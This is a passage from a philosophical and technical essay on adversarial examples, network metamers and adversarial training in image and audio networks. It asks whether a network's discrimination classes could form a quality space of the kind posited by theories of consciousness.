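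People might have chosen "bagel" over "pinwheel" because bagels are the right colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore also asked people to choose between the machine's first and second choices of label. For the golden blob, the second was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the machine's first choice for 71 per cent of the patterns. In another experiment, people saw handwritten digits that a network had misclassified after a slight alteration, and guessed which wrong digit the network had given. They did better than chance for 73 per cent of the digits. However, the alterations were visible, changing as many as 14 per cent of a digit's pixels.

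Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which the short list of answers made easier. In five further experiments, they varied the images, the answer options and the networks. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

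The two groups disagree mainly about whether people see the patterns as networks do, and on that point the reply is persuasive. A person can pick "bagel" for an orange blob without seeing a bagel. But they have to see the colour to guess from it, so neither study shows that people fail to discriminate the images. The abstract patterns also looked plainly odd, which makes them a poor test of alterations that people supposedly miss.

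Veerabadran and colleagues designed three more experiments to test small alterations. In each, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions came from the same photograph, so its original content could not favour either one. The maximum change to each pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. The bias in the table is how far people's choices differed from 50 per cent in the direction that the networks' responses predicted.

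| The two versions | People | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered towards the true category, and away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered towards a wrong category, and the same alteration mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards one wrong category, and towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The comparison between two wrong categories is the most informative. Merely covering up parts of the photograph would not make it look more like an elephant than a clock, and neither would a general sensitivity to speckle, since both versions contain speckle. People's visual systems must respond to something about the pattern that also affects the networks.

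The effect on people is small, although the same alterations are strong enough to change a network's label. It grew with the size of the alteration. In a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers puts the bias at 2 or 3 per cent for changes of up to 2 steps. If people made the biased choice 52.5 per cent of the time, it would take about 1,500 answers to distinguish their choices from guessing.

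The method also probably favours agreement with people. Veerabadran and colleagues made alterations that fooled a group of networks. Averaging across networks brings out shapes that people can identify, so these alterations may contain more of what people respond to than those made for a single network. The results therefore provide little evidence about patterns that affect only one network.

### Discrimination without a noticeable difference

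On Rosenthal's premise, people can choose correctly more often than chance only if the two images elicit different mental qualities. But under the usual criterion for a just noticeable difference, 75 per cent correct, two images would count as indistinguishable if people chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. Whether an adversarial example and its original belong to the same human discrimination class therefore depends on the score the experimenter requires, as it did with 50 dots and 51.

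The choice experiments also don't directly measure discrimination. A person might be able to tell two versions apart every time by their speckle but have almost no idea which is more like a cat, so their share of "correct" answers would be close to 50 per cent. The bias is therefore best read as a minimum for how much of the difference people register. An odd-one-out test, like the one Wallis and colleagues used with metamers, would measure how well people can tell the images apart.

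The bias resembles Raffman's finding that people's colour settings followed differences they had judged to be absent. But a bias in people's choices doesn't by itself show that the two versions looked the same to them, so it isn't enough to support the claim that discrimination can be finer than conscious appearance. An experimenter would also have to ask on each trial whether the person could see any difference, and check whether the bias persisted when the answer was no. Even then, as with Raffman's patches, the difference might have been conscious but too faint to report.

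The more secure conclusion is that networks and people weigh information differently. A pattern that decides a network's label only slightly influences a person's choice, because people give far more weight to the visible animal. This can be true even if human vision detects the pattern.

### How vulnerable newer networks are

Most of the failure rates above come from networks that are many years old. They show that trained networks can have adversarial examples, but they are not estimates of how often the image models of 2025 and 2026 fail.

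Veerabadran and colleagues noted in 2023 that networks become more robust as they and their training sets grow, and that some already handle certain kinds of noise better than people do. But robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial examples. Random noise caused the early digit network no errors, but smaller changes in the right direction made it fail every time.

Adversarial training can also make networks more robust. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described handwritten digits as the only visual task on which anyone had made networks robust to changes of more than negligible size.

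Researchers still treated the problem as open in early 2026. Besides the work on adversarial bugs, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses it theoretically for the family of networks that includes AlexNet and ResNet50. A theory of why such alterations exist does not establish how often a particular model fails. A failed search cannot rule out adversarial examples either, because another search might find one that the first missed.

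## How training changes what a network ignores and what it reacts to

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label to adversarial examples generated during training. The network learns to ignore small changes that would otherwise alter its answer, and its metamers become easier for people to recognise. But it can also learn to ignore differences that matter to people.

### Training on altered images

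Adversarial training repeats two steps:

1. Take a training photograph and search for the alteration, within a set limit, that pushes the network's output furthest from the correct label.
2. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the altered photograph its correct label.

In the earlier example, two features help separate dogs from cats. The second predicts the label better, but an adversary can reverse it with a shift that barely affects the first. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network to rely on the first.

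Suppose that people see only the first feature. If a network relies only on the second, its metamers match the original image in the second feature but keep whatever value the first had in the starting noise, so people cannot recognise them. The metamers of a network that relies only on the first feature match the original in what people see. Learning to ignore a feature can therefore make a network's metamers more recognisable.

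Real images have far more than two features, and Feather and colleagues did not know in advance what to expect, because a network that learns to ignore what people ignore might still ignore much that people notice. They tested three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet. For some, training limited the change in each pixel value to 4 or 8 steps out of 255. For others, it limited the total change to the equivalent of about 2 steps per value if spread evenly. For comparison, they also trained networks on random changes of the same size.

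Twenty people saw metamers from the ResNet50 networks, and another 20 saw metamers from the AlexNet networks. All five adversarially trained networks produced more recognisable metamers than the standard versions. Training with random alterations did not bring the same gain, so the benefit depends on the alterations' direction as well as their size. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs in every case. The scores may also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because people choosing from only 16 categories can often guess what a badly distorted image shows.

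The results for hearing were similar but less uniform. When the team altered the sound wave during training, four of the five networks produced more recognisable metamers than their standard versions, and the fifth showed no significant gain. When the team instead altered the cochleagram, the network's record of sound energy at each frequency over time, every network produced more recognisable metamers than both the standard networks and those trained on altered sound waves. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable.

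Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, had earlier used the stricter test of whether people can see any difference. Starting from noise, they generated images that matched photographs at the second-to-last stage of a standard ResNet50 or an adversarially trained one. Twelve people then tried to distinguish these images from the originals using peripheral vision. In one task they picked the odd one out of three peripheral images, and in another they matched an image at the centre of gaze to one of two in the periphery.

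People could nearly always tell the standard network's images from the originals, however far into their peripheral vision the images appeared. Their performance on the adversarially trained network's images fell with distance from the center of gaze and was close to chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. It fell in much the same way for images that preserved a photograph's local texture statistics, like those in the earlier work on peripheral vision. Harrington and Deza infer that adversarially trained networks discard information somewhat as peripheral vision does.

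The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texture images had been tuned to be about as distorted as the network's images. People also miss many differences 30 degrees from the centre of gaze that are obvious at the centre, where the network's images still looked unlike the originals.

### Robustness is a poor guide to metamers

If adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable by making networks robust, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how well people recognised metamers from the final stage. Across 17 hearing networks, the correlation was 0.63 for metamers from a late stage. But both correlations mainly reflect the difference between networks with and without adversarial training.

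A gap between two groups can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose four standard networks rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in robustness and 2, 4, 1 and 3 in recognisability. Four adversarially trained networks rank 5, 6, 7 and 8 in robustness and 6, 8, 5 and 7 in recognisability. The rank correlation across all eight is 0.76, although it is zero within each group.

To remove the gap, the team took 25 adversarially trained networks from a public benchmark. The networks varied considerably in both robustness and recognisability, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent range for the true correlation is about −0.1 to 0.6.

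Robustness to unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, was no better at predicting how recognisable a network's metamers were. Networks trained on very large datasets tend to have this robustness. On two common tests of it, the correlations with recognisability were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant.

A comparison between two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. One, LowpassAlexNet, reduces aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network shrinks its activations by keeping only some values, such as every second one. For example, a row of thin stripes with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, the same result as for a solid black row. If the stripes move by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, the same as for a solid white row.

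LowpassAlexNet blurs the values before discarding any. If it averages each value with its neighbour, the stripes become a row of 0.5s and match a flat grey. People also see grey when thin stripes are too far away to make out, so the images this network cannot distinguish are ones that people could also confuse.

The other network, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two networks were about equally robust to adversarial examples, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. Yet 20 people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better than VOneAlexNet's. The improvement was largest for metamers from intermediate stages, and reducing aliasing did little to make those from the final stages more recognisable.

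A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or have recognisable metamers without being robust, because the two properties concern different sets of images. A robust network gives the right label to every image that people cannot distinguish from a photograph. Its metamers are recognisable if people can still tell what the photograph shows from any image that the network cannot distinguish from it.

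*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. It is perfectly robust because no change to an image can alter its answer, but it puts all possible images in one class. In the toy eye, multiplying all the sensor readings by 100 makes the eye react 100 times more strongly to small changes without changing which inputs are metamers.

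The two failures can also share a cause. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that decides whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Each point is a list of 500 numbers, and its distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of their squares. The classifier leaves out ten of the numbers when it calculates this distance, but it is still almost always right because ten numbers out of 500 usually contribute very little.

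Suppose the classifier labels a point "large" when the distance it calculates is above 1.15. An adversary can move a point along the large sphere until the 490 numbers the classifier uses account for a distance of 1.1 and the ten it ignores account for 0.69. The point is still on the large sphere, but the classifier now labels it "small". The adversary can also take a point on the small sphere and add 0.83 in the ignored numbers. This moves the point to the large sphere, but the classifier still labels it "small". Both errors occur because the classifier ignores the same ten numbers.

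### When robustness goes too far

Tramèr and colleagues found that the more robust a network was to small changes, the less often its labels matched people's labels for images that had changed category. This seems to contradict the improvement in metamers.

Their argument starts from the limit that adversarial training places on the size of alterations. Suppose the smallest edit that turns a certain "3" into a "5" measures 3 units, while slightly thickening the whole digit measures 5 units and leaves it a "3". A network trained to ignore changes of up to 2 units may still mislabel the thicker digit. If engineers raise the limit to 5 units, the network has to label the edited digit "3", although people now read it as a "5". No limit avoids both errors, because the measure of size doesn't follow human judgment.

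A better measure of size would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own category than to any image of another. A classifier could then keep one example of each digit and correctly label any new image by its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides a perfect measure, with a distance of 0 between images that get the same label and 1 between all others.

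The team then tested real networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and altered the original towards it. One version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average when it succeeded. Two others changed every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

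Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of people agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded for 55 digits when it changed a few pixels, for 21 with the limit of 0.3 and for 37 with the limit of 0.4. Edits by hand succeeded far more often at 0.4.

The table shows how often each network agreed with people's new label for images whose label had changed. All the networks agreed with people on 99 per cent of unaltered digits. Sparse, ABS and Binary-ABS are networks that other researchers designed to resist adversarial examples.

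| Network | A few pixels changed | Changes of up to 0.3 | Changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, limit of 0.3 per pixel | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, limit on total change | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks alterations outside the limits a defence was designed to cover, so those figures do not show that the defence failed at what it was meant to do. The defended networks' other figures are all lower than the undefended network's for the same kind of alteration. The samples are small, though, and the undefended network also missed most of the changes at 0.3. It did better at 0.4, probably because larger alterations are more likely to change a network's answer.

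In a more controlled comparison that used a single network design and varied only the training limit, agreement with people fell as the limit rose from 0 to 0.4. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The added invariance also extended to larger changes than the added robustness did. Training with a limit of 0.2 gave almost no protection against adversarial examples at 0.3, but it made the network more likely to miss a real change of digit at that size.

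A network that has been mathematically proven robust can also disagree with people about altered images. Another team had proved that their network would keep the correct label for at least 87 per cent of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by that amount, the network kept the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even when a change leads people to choose a different one.

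Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits and hardly any in-between shapes. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST that survives large alterations but is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in general. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the disagreement with people, though networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended one.

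### Whether the two findings conflict

Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it to match a network's activations at a chosen stage. Tramèr and colleagues made small edits to an existing digit and checked only whether the final label stayed the same. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

For example, suppose adding strokes to close the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, and s is the brightness of those strokes. Ordinary 3s have s = 0, ordinary 8s have s = 1, and people start to see an 8 at s = 0.3. A network trained to withstand changes in s of up to 0.4 can answer "8" whenever s is above 0.5. An altered 3 then reaches at most 0.4 and an altered 8 stays at or above 0.6, so the network keeps the original label for both.

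If the last stage before the label records s exactly, every metamer of a 3 at that stage has s = 0 and looks like a 3 to people. But the network also outputs "3" at s = 0.35, where people see an 8. Its classes therefore match human perception in this respect under the exact criterion but not under the decision criterion.

The findings are therefore compatible. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about earlier work, which found that robust networks rarely produce similar last-stage activations for images that people put in different categories. They note that their argument is about a network's labels and implies nothing about its earlier stages.

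In some networks, however, the two tests would reveal the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This step makes the classifier highly robust to small changes, but it can also turn a picture that people read as a 1 and one they read as a 4 into identical inputs. In the example above, strokes with s = 0.35 would disappear, making that 8 an exact metamer of the 3 at every later stage.

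The size of the limit also matters. The per-pixel limits for the photograph networks were at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03 of the full range, which is roughly a tenth of the limits that caused the worst failures with digits. Changes that small seldom alter what people see in a photograph, but this isn't guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which changes of 16 steps made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain.

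No network appeared in both studies. A direct test would be to synthesize metamers for the robust digit networks, and to edit photographs by hand to see whether robust image networks miss the change. Until someone does this, it remains possible that adversarial training improves intermediate stages and harms final decisions in the same network.

### Invariances that belong to one network

An invariance that people lack could be common to all networks trained on the same task or idiosyncratic to one network. To find out which, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks for the same sense and averaged how often those networks chose the right category.

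The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50 or metamers from the self-supervised networks. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks and from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet, which people also found easier to recognise.

Across all stages of all the networks, how well other networks recognised the metamers correlated closely with how well people did (0.86 for vision and 0.94 for hearing). If every network ignored the same things and only people noticed them, the other networks would have recognised metamers that people could not. They mostly failed where people failed, so the cause seems to lie largely in the network that produced the metamers.

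The size of the correlations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because differences between stages would produce a strong correlation on their own. Early-stage metamers closely resemble the original, so nearly all people and networks recognise them, while late-stage metamers are generally hard for both. These differences cannot explain why adversarial training helped both people and other networks recognise metamers from the same stage of the same design, so that result is better evidence of idiosyncratic invariances.

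Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. If it had replaced them with equally idiosyncratic ones, the new metamers would have been just as hard for other networks to recognize.

Such invariances may arise because current networks have more adjustable weights than the training data can determine. Many settings of the weights label ordinary photographs equally well, and training finds one of them. Two networks can therefore label nearly every photograph the same way but respond very differently to images unlike their training data.

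Each person might also have invariances, and therefore metamers, that nobody else shares. The networks would then be less unusual than they seem. Researchers cannot check this by the same method, because they cannot read all the activations in a brain. Feather and colleagues argue against it because changes to training and design greatly reduced such invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need them. Their argument shows only that people could lack these invariances.

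### Matching several networks at once

If each network's oddities are its own, an image that matches another for several networks at once should have fewer of them. For example, of the two devices from the beginning, the toy eye cannot detect the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), and the camera cannot detect (0, 0, 1, −1). No change to a light is invisible to both, so two lights that match for both devices must be identical.

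This could explain why Lukas and colleagues obtained recognisable late-stage metamers when they matched four conventional image networks at once, but not when they matched single networks. Accuracy for the late-stage metamers, averaged over the networks tested on them, was 42 per cent, compared with below 20 per cent for most of the team's earlier attempts. The drawback was that accuracy for early-stage metamers was only 48 per cent, which is rather low for a stage whose metamers are usually easy to recognise.

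The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the single conventional network, VGG-19, was not one of the group of four. But AlexNet and ResNet50 were in the group, and Feather and colleagues had already found that people could not recognise late-stage metamers of either network alone. The improvement therefore fits the view that much of what makes these metamers unrecognisable is specific to each network.

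Vision transformers are harder to explain in this way, since matching four standard ones at once did not solve the problem. Transformers may share some invariances that people and other designs lack, in which case adding more transformers would not remove them. Alternatively, the search may work less well on transformers.

Metamers from four adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve the overall look of an image while losing details that other networks need. The study had no human participants, so the low recognition scores may also partly reflect mistakes by the judging networks.

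## Whether a network's discrimination classes define a quality space

Training changes which inputs a network can tell apart. A standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one therefore have different discrimination classes, although they share a design. According to quality-space theory, a person who learns to tell more colours apart gains mental qualities. If the theory extends to networks, the two versions of ResNet50 have different quality spaces. An argument for extending it needs four premises:

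1. The role of a mental quality in discrimination determines which quality it is.
2. Trained networks discriminate inputs in the sense that matters for mental qualities.
3. Which inputs a network discriminates is a fact about the network and does not depend on a criterion that the experimenter chooses.
4. These facts put the inputs in an order as well as sorting them into classes.

If all four claims are true, what a network discriminates determines its quality space. Rosenthal applies his account to people and other animals but does not extend it to networks.

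### Discrimination or similarity

Rosenthal defines a quality as whatever property of a perceptual state lets the perceiver tell a stimulus from its closest neighbours. Austen Clark instead starts from how alike the qualities are. His approach may be easier to apply to a network in one respect, because a researcher can calculate the distance between any two sets of activations without sorting inputs into classes. However, people can judge how alike two colours look, and a network that only names animals isn't built to make such judgments. A language model can be asked whether orange is more like red or green, but it was trained on text in which people describe colours, so its answer may only repeat what they wrote.

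W. V. Quine suggested a nonverbal test of similarity. If an animal trained to respond to stimulus A also responds to B but not to C, then A is more like B than like C. Rosenthal rejects this test as a basis for quality spaces because it leaves many stimuli uncompared, and because he thinks different kinds of trained response would almost certainly give very different results.

Researchers could run Quine's test on a network by training a new readout on one of its stages, but the results could vary. Suppose a pair of units has activations (1, 0) for image A, (1, 1) for image B and (0, 0) for image C. A readout that responds to A because the first unit is above 0.5 also responds to B but not to C. One that responds to A because the second unit is below 0.5 also responds to C but not to B. Whether A is more like B or C depends on what the readout learned, so similarity is no easier to establish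 in a network than discrimination.

Quality-space theorists posit mental qualities because something psychological has to explain how people tell stimuli apart. There is also reason to doubt that this premise carries over to networks. Researchers can read every activation in a network and calculate every output from them, which seems to leave nothing for a mental property to explain. A similar worry about people is that conscious qualities would then have no role. Rosenthal's reply to that worry has force because nearly everyone grants that people have such qualities, but nobody has to grant that ResNet50 does.

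A defender can coherently say that the activations and the qualities are the same thing under two descriptions, as they might be in a brain. But this assumes that the network's states are mental, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

### Encoding a difference and responding to it

Two inputs can produce different activations in a network but the same answer, as often happened in the reversible classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues built. This classifier discriminates every pair of images if discrimination requires only different activations, but far fewer if it requires different answers.

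The human case is a guide to how to treat networks. Suppose that cells in someone's retina respond differently to two lights, but that later cells cancel the difference. No test would show that the person could tell the lights apart, and there would be no reason to assign the lights different qualities. Rosenthal requires some indication that a person registers two stimuli as distinct, but he accepts any kind, including forced guesses and priming, in which a stimulus that a person does not notice affects the response to a later one.

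By the same standard, a difference inside a network counts only if it can affect an output. The output can be a probability as well as a label, since two pictures with the same label can get different probabilities.

This standard treats responses as evidence of the states that cause them, so it does not reduce qualities to behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description on which they take consciousness to depend. A behavioural description covers a system's inputs and outputs, while a computational one also covers how the system gets from one to the other. Two networks could give the same output for every input and still have different internal states. Quality-space theory is about internal states, but it can use only the differences between them that affect some response.

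### The camera objection

Trained networks meet this standard, but so do much simpler devices. The camera from the toy example has metamers, and it records different values for other lights. These values affect the picture it stores. Noise in a real camera's sensor limits how small a difference it can register, so a tester could count the just noticeable steps from one light to another. So if discrimination is enough for a device to have mental qualities, cameras have them.

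Rosenthal writes that people making perceptual decisions function "somewhat like measuring devices" to explain why people judge stimuli more reliably than they judge their own experiences. The comparison may seem to invite this objection, but it doesn't imply anything about whether measuring devices have qualities.

His account also suggests a reply. Mental qualities are properties of perceptual states, and a camera has no perceptual states because it only records light for someone else to look at. This reply requires an account of what makes a state perceptual. One suggestion is that the system itself uses the state to deal with its surroundings. Rosenthal adds that perceiving typically involves an interaction between qualities and concepts. For example, a person who sees a patch of red can take it to be a ripe tomato and decide to pick it.

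An image classifier such as AlexNet does more than record light, because it sorts pictures into categories. But it takes no actions and pursues no goals, and only people use its labels. If an engineer installs the same network, with the same weights, in a robot that uses the labels to keep away from dogs, the network's states guide what the robot does, so the case for calling them perceptual is stronger. But each input still produces the same activations, so the discrimination classes are the same.

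A network has the same discrimination classes whether it runs in a robot or on an engineer's desk, so the classes cannot show whether its states have mental qualities. At most, they show how those qualities would be related if there were any.

Someone could instead accept that cameras have mental qualities. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because Rosenthal holds that mental qualities can occur without consciousness. But "mental quality" would then mean little more than a difference that a device registers, so learning that a network has a quality space would no longer be very interesting.

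### What could set the tolerance

Even if a network's states are perceptual, the three criteria for telling inputs apart give it very different numbers of qualities. Under the exact criterion, a language model that gives every prompt a different internal state would have a separate quality for every prompt. Under the decision criterion, a classifier with 1,000 labels would have at most 1,000 qualities, and all the pictures it labels as teapots would share one. The tolerance criterion can give almost any number in between, depending on the distance the researcher picks.

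Experimenters who test people also choose what score counts as discrimination. That choice doesn't change the order of the stimuli, but changing the criterion for a network can reverse which pairs match, as switching from the tolerance criterion to the decision criterion did for the single unit h. If the network has a quality space of its own, something about the network has to justify using one criterion rather than another.

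Noise limits what people can discriminate, so it is an obvious candidate for setting a network's tolerance, but most networks run without noise. Engineers can add it, but the amount they add does not determine a tolerance by itself.

For example, suppose that each of the 2,048 units at a late stage of ResNet50 has independent noise, and that switching from one image to another raises every unit's average activation by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An observer who compares one noisy reading of a single unit for each image will identify which image has the higher average activation about 53 per cent of the time. An observer who combines the readings from all 2,048 units will be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

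The network's own readout can fill this gap, because training has already set how much weight the readout gives each unit. But measuring just noticeable differences also requires responses that vary from trial to trial. Language models commonly provide this variation by picking each word at random according to the probabilities they have calculated.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 50 per cent of the time to one prompt and 58 per cent to another. Someone who sees a single answer and guesses which prompt produced it can be right 54 per cent of the time at best. To reach 75 per cent, the two probabilities would have to differ by 50 percentage points. If the person sees 100 answers to the same prompt, a difference of 8 points is enough to reach nearly 80 per cent. The experimenter must therefore decide how many answers to allow per trial. One is a natural choice because it resembles the usual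 tests on people.

This gives a tolerance that comes from the trained system, but only for one question. A general-purpose model can answer many others, and two inputs that get the same answer to one question may get different answers to another. A reasonable rule would count two inputs as different if any response the network can already give distinguishes them well enough.

The word "already" matters because Rosenthal allows researchers to train animals to respond differently to two stimuli, which can reveal what the animals are able to discriminate. The closest equivalent for a network is to keep its stages fixed and train a new readout on one of them. Noise limits how fine a difference such training can reveal in an animal, but in a network without noise, some readout can separate any two sets of activations that differ at all, so this test is equivalent to the exact criterion.

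A whole network with a fixed set of responses plausibly has discrimination classes of its own, but a single stage has them only if something in the network determines which differences at that stage count. Exact metamers at a stage that all the information must pass through avoid this problem, because no later response can distinguish them.

### From classes to distances

A list of discrimination classes shows which inputs match, but not how similar the classes are. If a network sorts pictures into huskies, wolves and teapots, the list doesn't show that huskies are more similar to wolves than to teapots. Rosenthal measures similarity by the number of just noticeable differences, so a researcher would need a chain of inputs, each just distinguishable from the one before.

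The length of a chain can depend on its route, but this isn't a problem for metamers in colour vision. If an experimenter gradually fades the light (2, 3, 2, 3) into its metamer (3, 2, 3, 2), the toy eye's readings stay at (5, 5, 5), because every mixture along the way is a metamer of both lights. The number of steps between the two lights is therefore zero, as it should be.

Networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways. Suppose a small network computes the absolute difference in brightness between two pixels. The images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both give 0.6, so they are metamers. But the image halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0. If the smallest detectable change in output is 0.1, an experimenter who fades one image into the other will count six steps down and six steps back up.

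A distance of 12 steps would make no sense for two images that the network cannot tell apart. The researcher therefore has to measure distance by the shortest chain, which has no steps when two inputs match. This departs from Rosenthal's procedure, which works outwards from a stimulus in tiny physical changes, because the shortest chain can jump between inputs that are physically far apart.

The table shows results that such chains could give for a network with unrecognisable metamers and adversarial examples. For simplicity, a late stage places each image on a single scale, and the smallest change the network can discriminate is 1. The numbers are invented, but their pattern follows the experiments on late-stage metamers and on Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries.

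| Image | Position on the scale | Steps from the dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-like metamer of that photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph of another dog | 3 | 3 |
| The dog photograph with a tiny alteration | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of an ostrich | 10 | 10 |

A quality space built from these steps would assign the same quality to the dog photograph and the noise. It would put the altered photograph of the dog one step from the ostrich and nine steps from the original. This is very unlike human vision. But the distances are consistent with each other and order the images as well as a set of human discriminations would, so odd classes and hypersensitivity do not prevent a network from having an ordering.

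Chains based on labels are much less informative. Under the decision criterion, two images on either side of a category boundary are just noticeably different, because they get different labels but would get the same label if they were any closer. In many of the networks researchers have attacked, a tiny change to a photograph can move it into any category the attacker chooses.

If every category borders every other, "husky" is one step from both "wolf" and "teapot", and all the labels are equally far apart. Placing 1,000 points at equal distances from each other takes 999 dimensions, and no label in such a space is more similar to one label than to another. Labels can give an order in simpler cases. If a network sorts grey patches into dark, medium and bright, any gradual change from dark to bright has to pass through medium.

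Chains based on a tolerance do produce a detailed order, but that order may come from the researcher's choice of distance measure. When enough inputs are available, the number of steps in the shortest chain is roughly the distance between the two sets of activations divided by the tolerance, so counting steps only reproduces that measure.

Distances between activations can be arbitrary. Suppose that, compared with image A, image B raises one unit's activation by 3 and image C raises a second unit's activation by 2. B is further from A than C is. Doubling the second unit's activations and halving the weights that the next stage gives to that unit changes no output, but C is now 4 away from A and B is still 3 away. Dividing both distances by the size of A's activations does not restore the original order.

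Such a division can also make the result depend on which input serves as the reference. Activations of 1 and 1.105 differ by 10.5 per cent of the smaller number but 9.5 per cent of the larger, so a tolerance of 10 per cent separates them only when the smaller is the reference. Rosenthal accepts that just noticeable differences are not always symmetrical in people either, and says there are standard ways to adjust for this. The dependence on the units' scales is more serious, because it can change which of two images is closer to a third.

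The readout helps here too. Suppose the output is the activation of B's unit plus three times the activation of C's unit. Replacing A with B changes the output by 3, and replacing A with C changes it by 6. After the engineer's adjustment, C's unit changes by 4 and has a weight of 1.5, so the output still changes by 6. An order based on effects on the output is therefore a fact about the network, while an order based on raw activations depends on how the units are scaled.

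Even this order is not yet a quality space in Rosenthal's sense, because it compares whole images. He gives each sense a separate space for each property, so vision has one for colour and others for size, shape and location. Clark thinks location involves no qualities, but neither he nor Rosenthal posits a single quality for an entire scene. To find a network's colour space, a researcher would have to present patches that differ only in colour and count the steps between them. The other properties would need the same procedure.

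A network's responses may not divide up in this way. It might distinguish plain red patches from green ones but give the same response to a photograph and a noise image that differ in colour at nearly every point. Its colour space would then describe how it responds to patches but little about how it responds to photographs.

The argument therefore supports the conclusion that if a network's states are perceptual, and if its existing responses determine what counts as a difference, then those responses can fix an ordering of its inputs. Researchers have to test each network to find out whether its ordering contains anything like colours or shapes.

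### The quality-space indicator for AI systems

Researchers already use a version of this idea to assess AI systems. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025) presents the general method. It derives indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness and uses them to help estimate how likely a particular system is to be conscious.

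One proposed indicator of consciousness is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'". It comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, a higher-order theory on which a perceptual state becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism identifies it as a reliable representation of the world rather than noise. The theory adds quality spaces to explain why conscious states feel the way they do. On this account, to experience the red of a tulip, a system must implicitly grasp that it is similar to the red of an apple and different from the green of a new leaf.

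The coding requirement is a hypothesis about where this implicit knowledge comes from. Coding is sparse if relatively few neurons or units represent each quality, and smooth if the representation varies continuously rather than just sorting stimuli into absolute categories. Deep networks may meet the requirement fairly easily, since their activations can vary continuously and standard training methods can make them sparse.

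Discrimination classes provide no evidence about whether a network's code is sparse, which can only be determined by reading the activations. Suppose a network represents two colours as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that only one unit is active for each. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units are now active for both colours, so the code is no longer sparse. If the next stage reverses the rotation, all the outputs stay the same. The distance between the colours is also still about 1.41, so every class and every chain is unchanged.

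The classes are more relevant to smoothness. Labels alone cannot establish it, because they are absolute categories, which the indicator contrasts with smooth coding. Chains of small differences can show whether the representation changes gradually, but adversarial examples complicate the answer. A network's activations can vary continuously with its input and still change enormously when every pixel changes slightly in the right direction. Such a network is smooth in the mathematical sense, but images that look alike to people can have very different representations. Almost any deep network satisfies the indicator if it requires only continuity, but many fail for some stimuli if it requires similar representations for stimuli that people judge to be similar.

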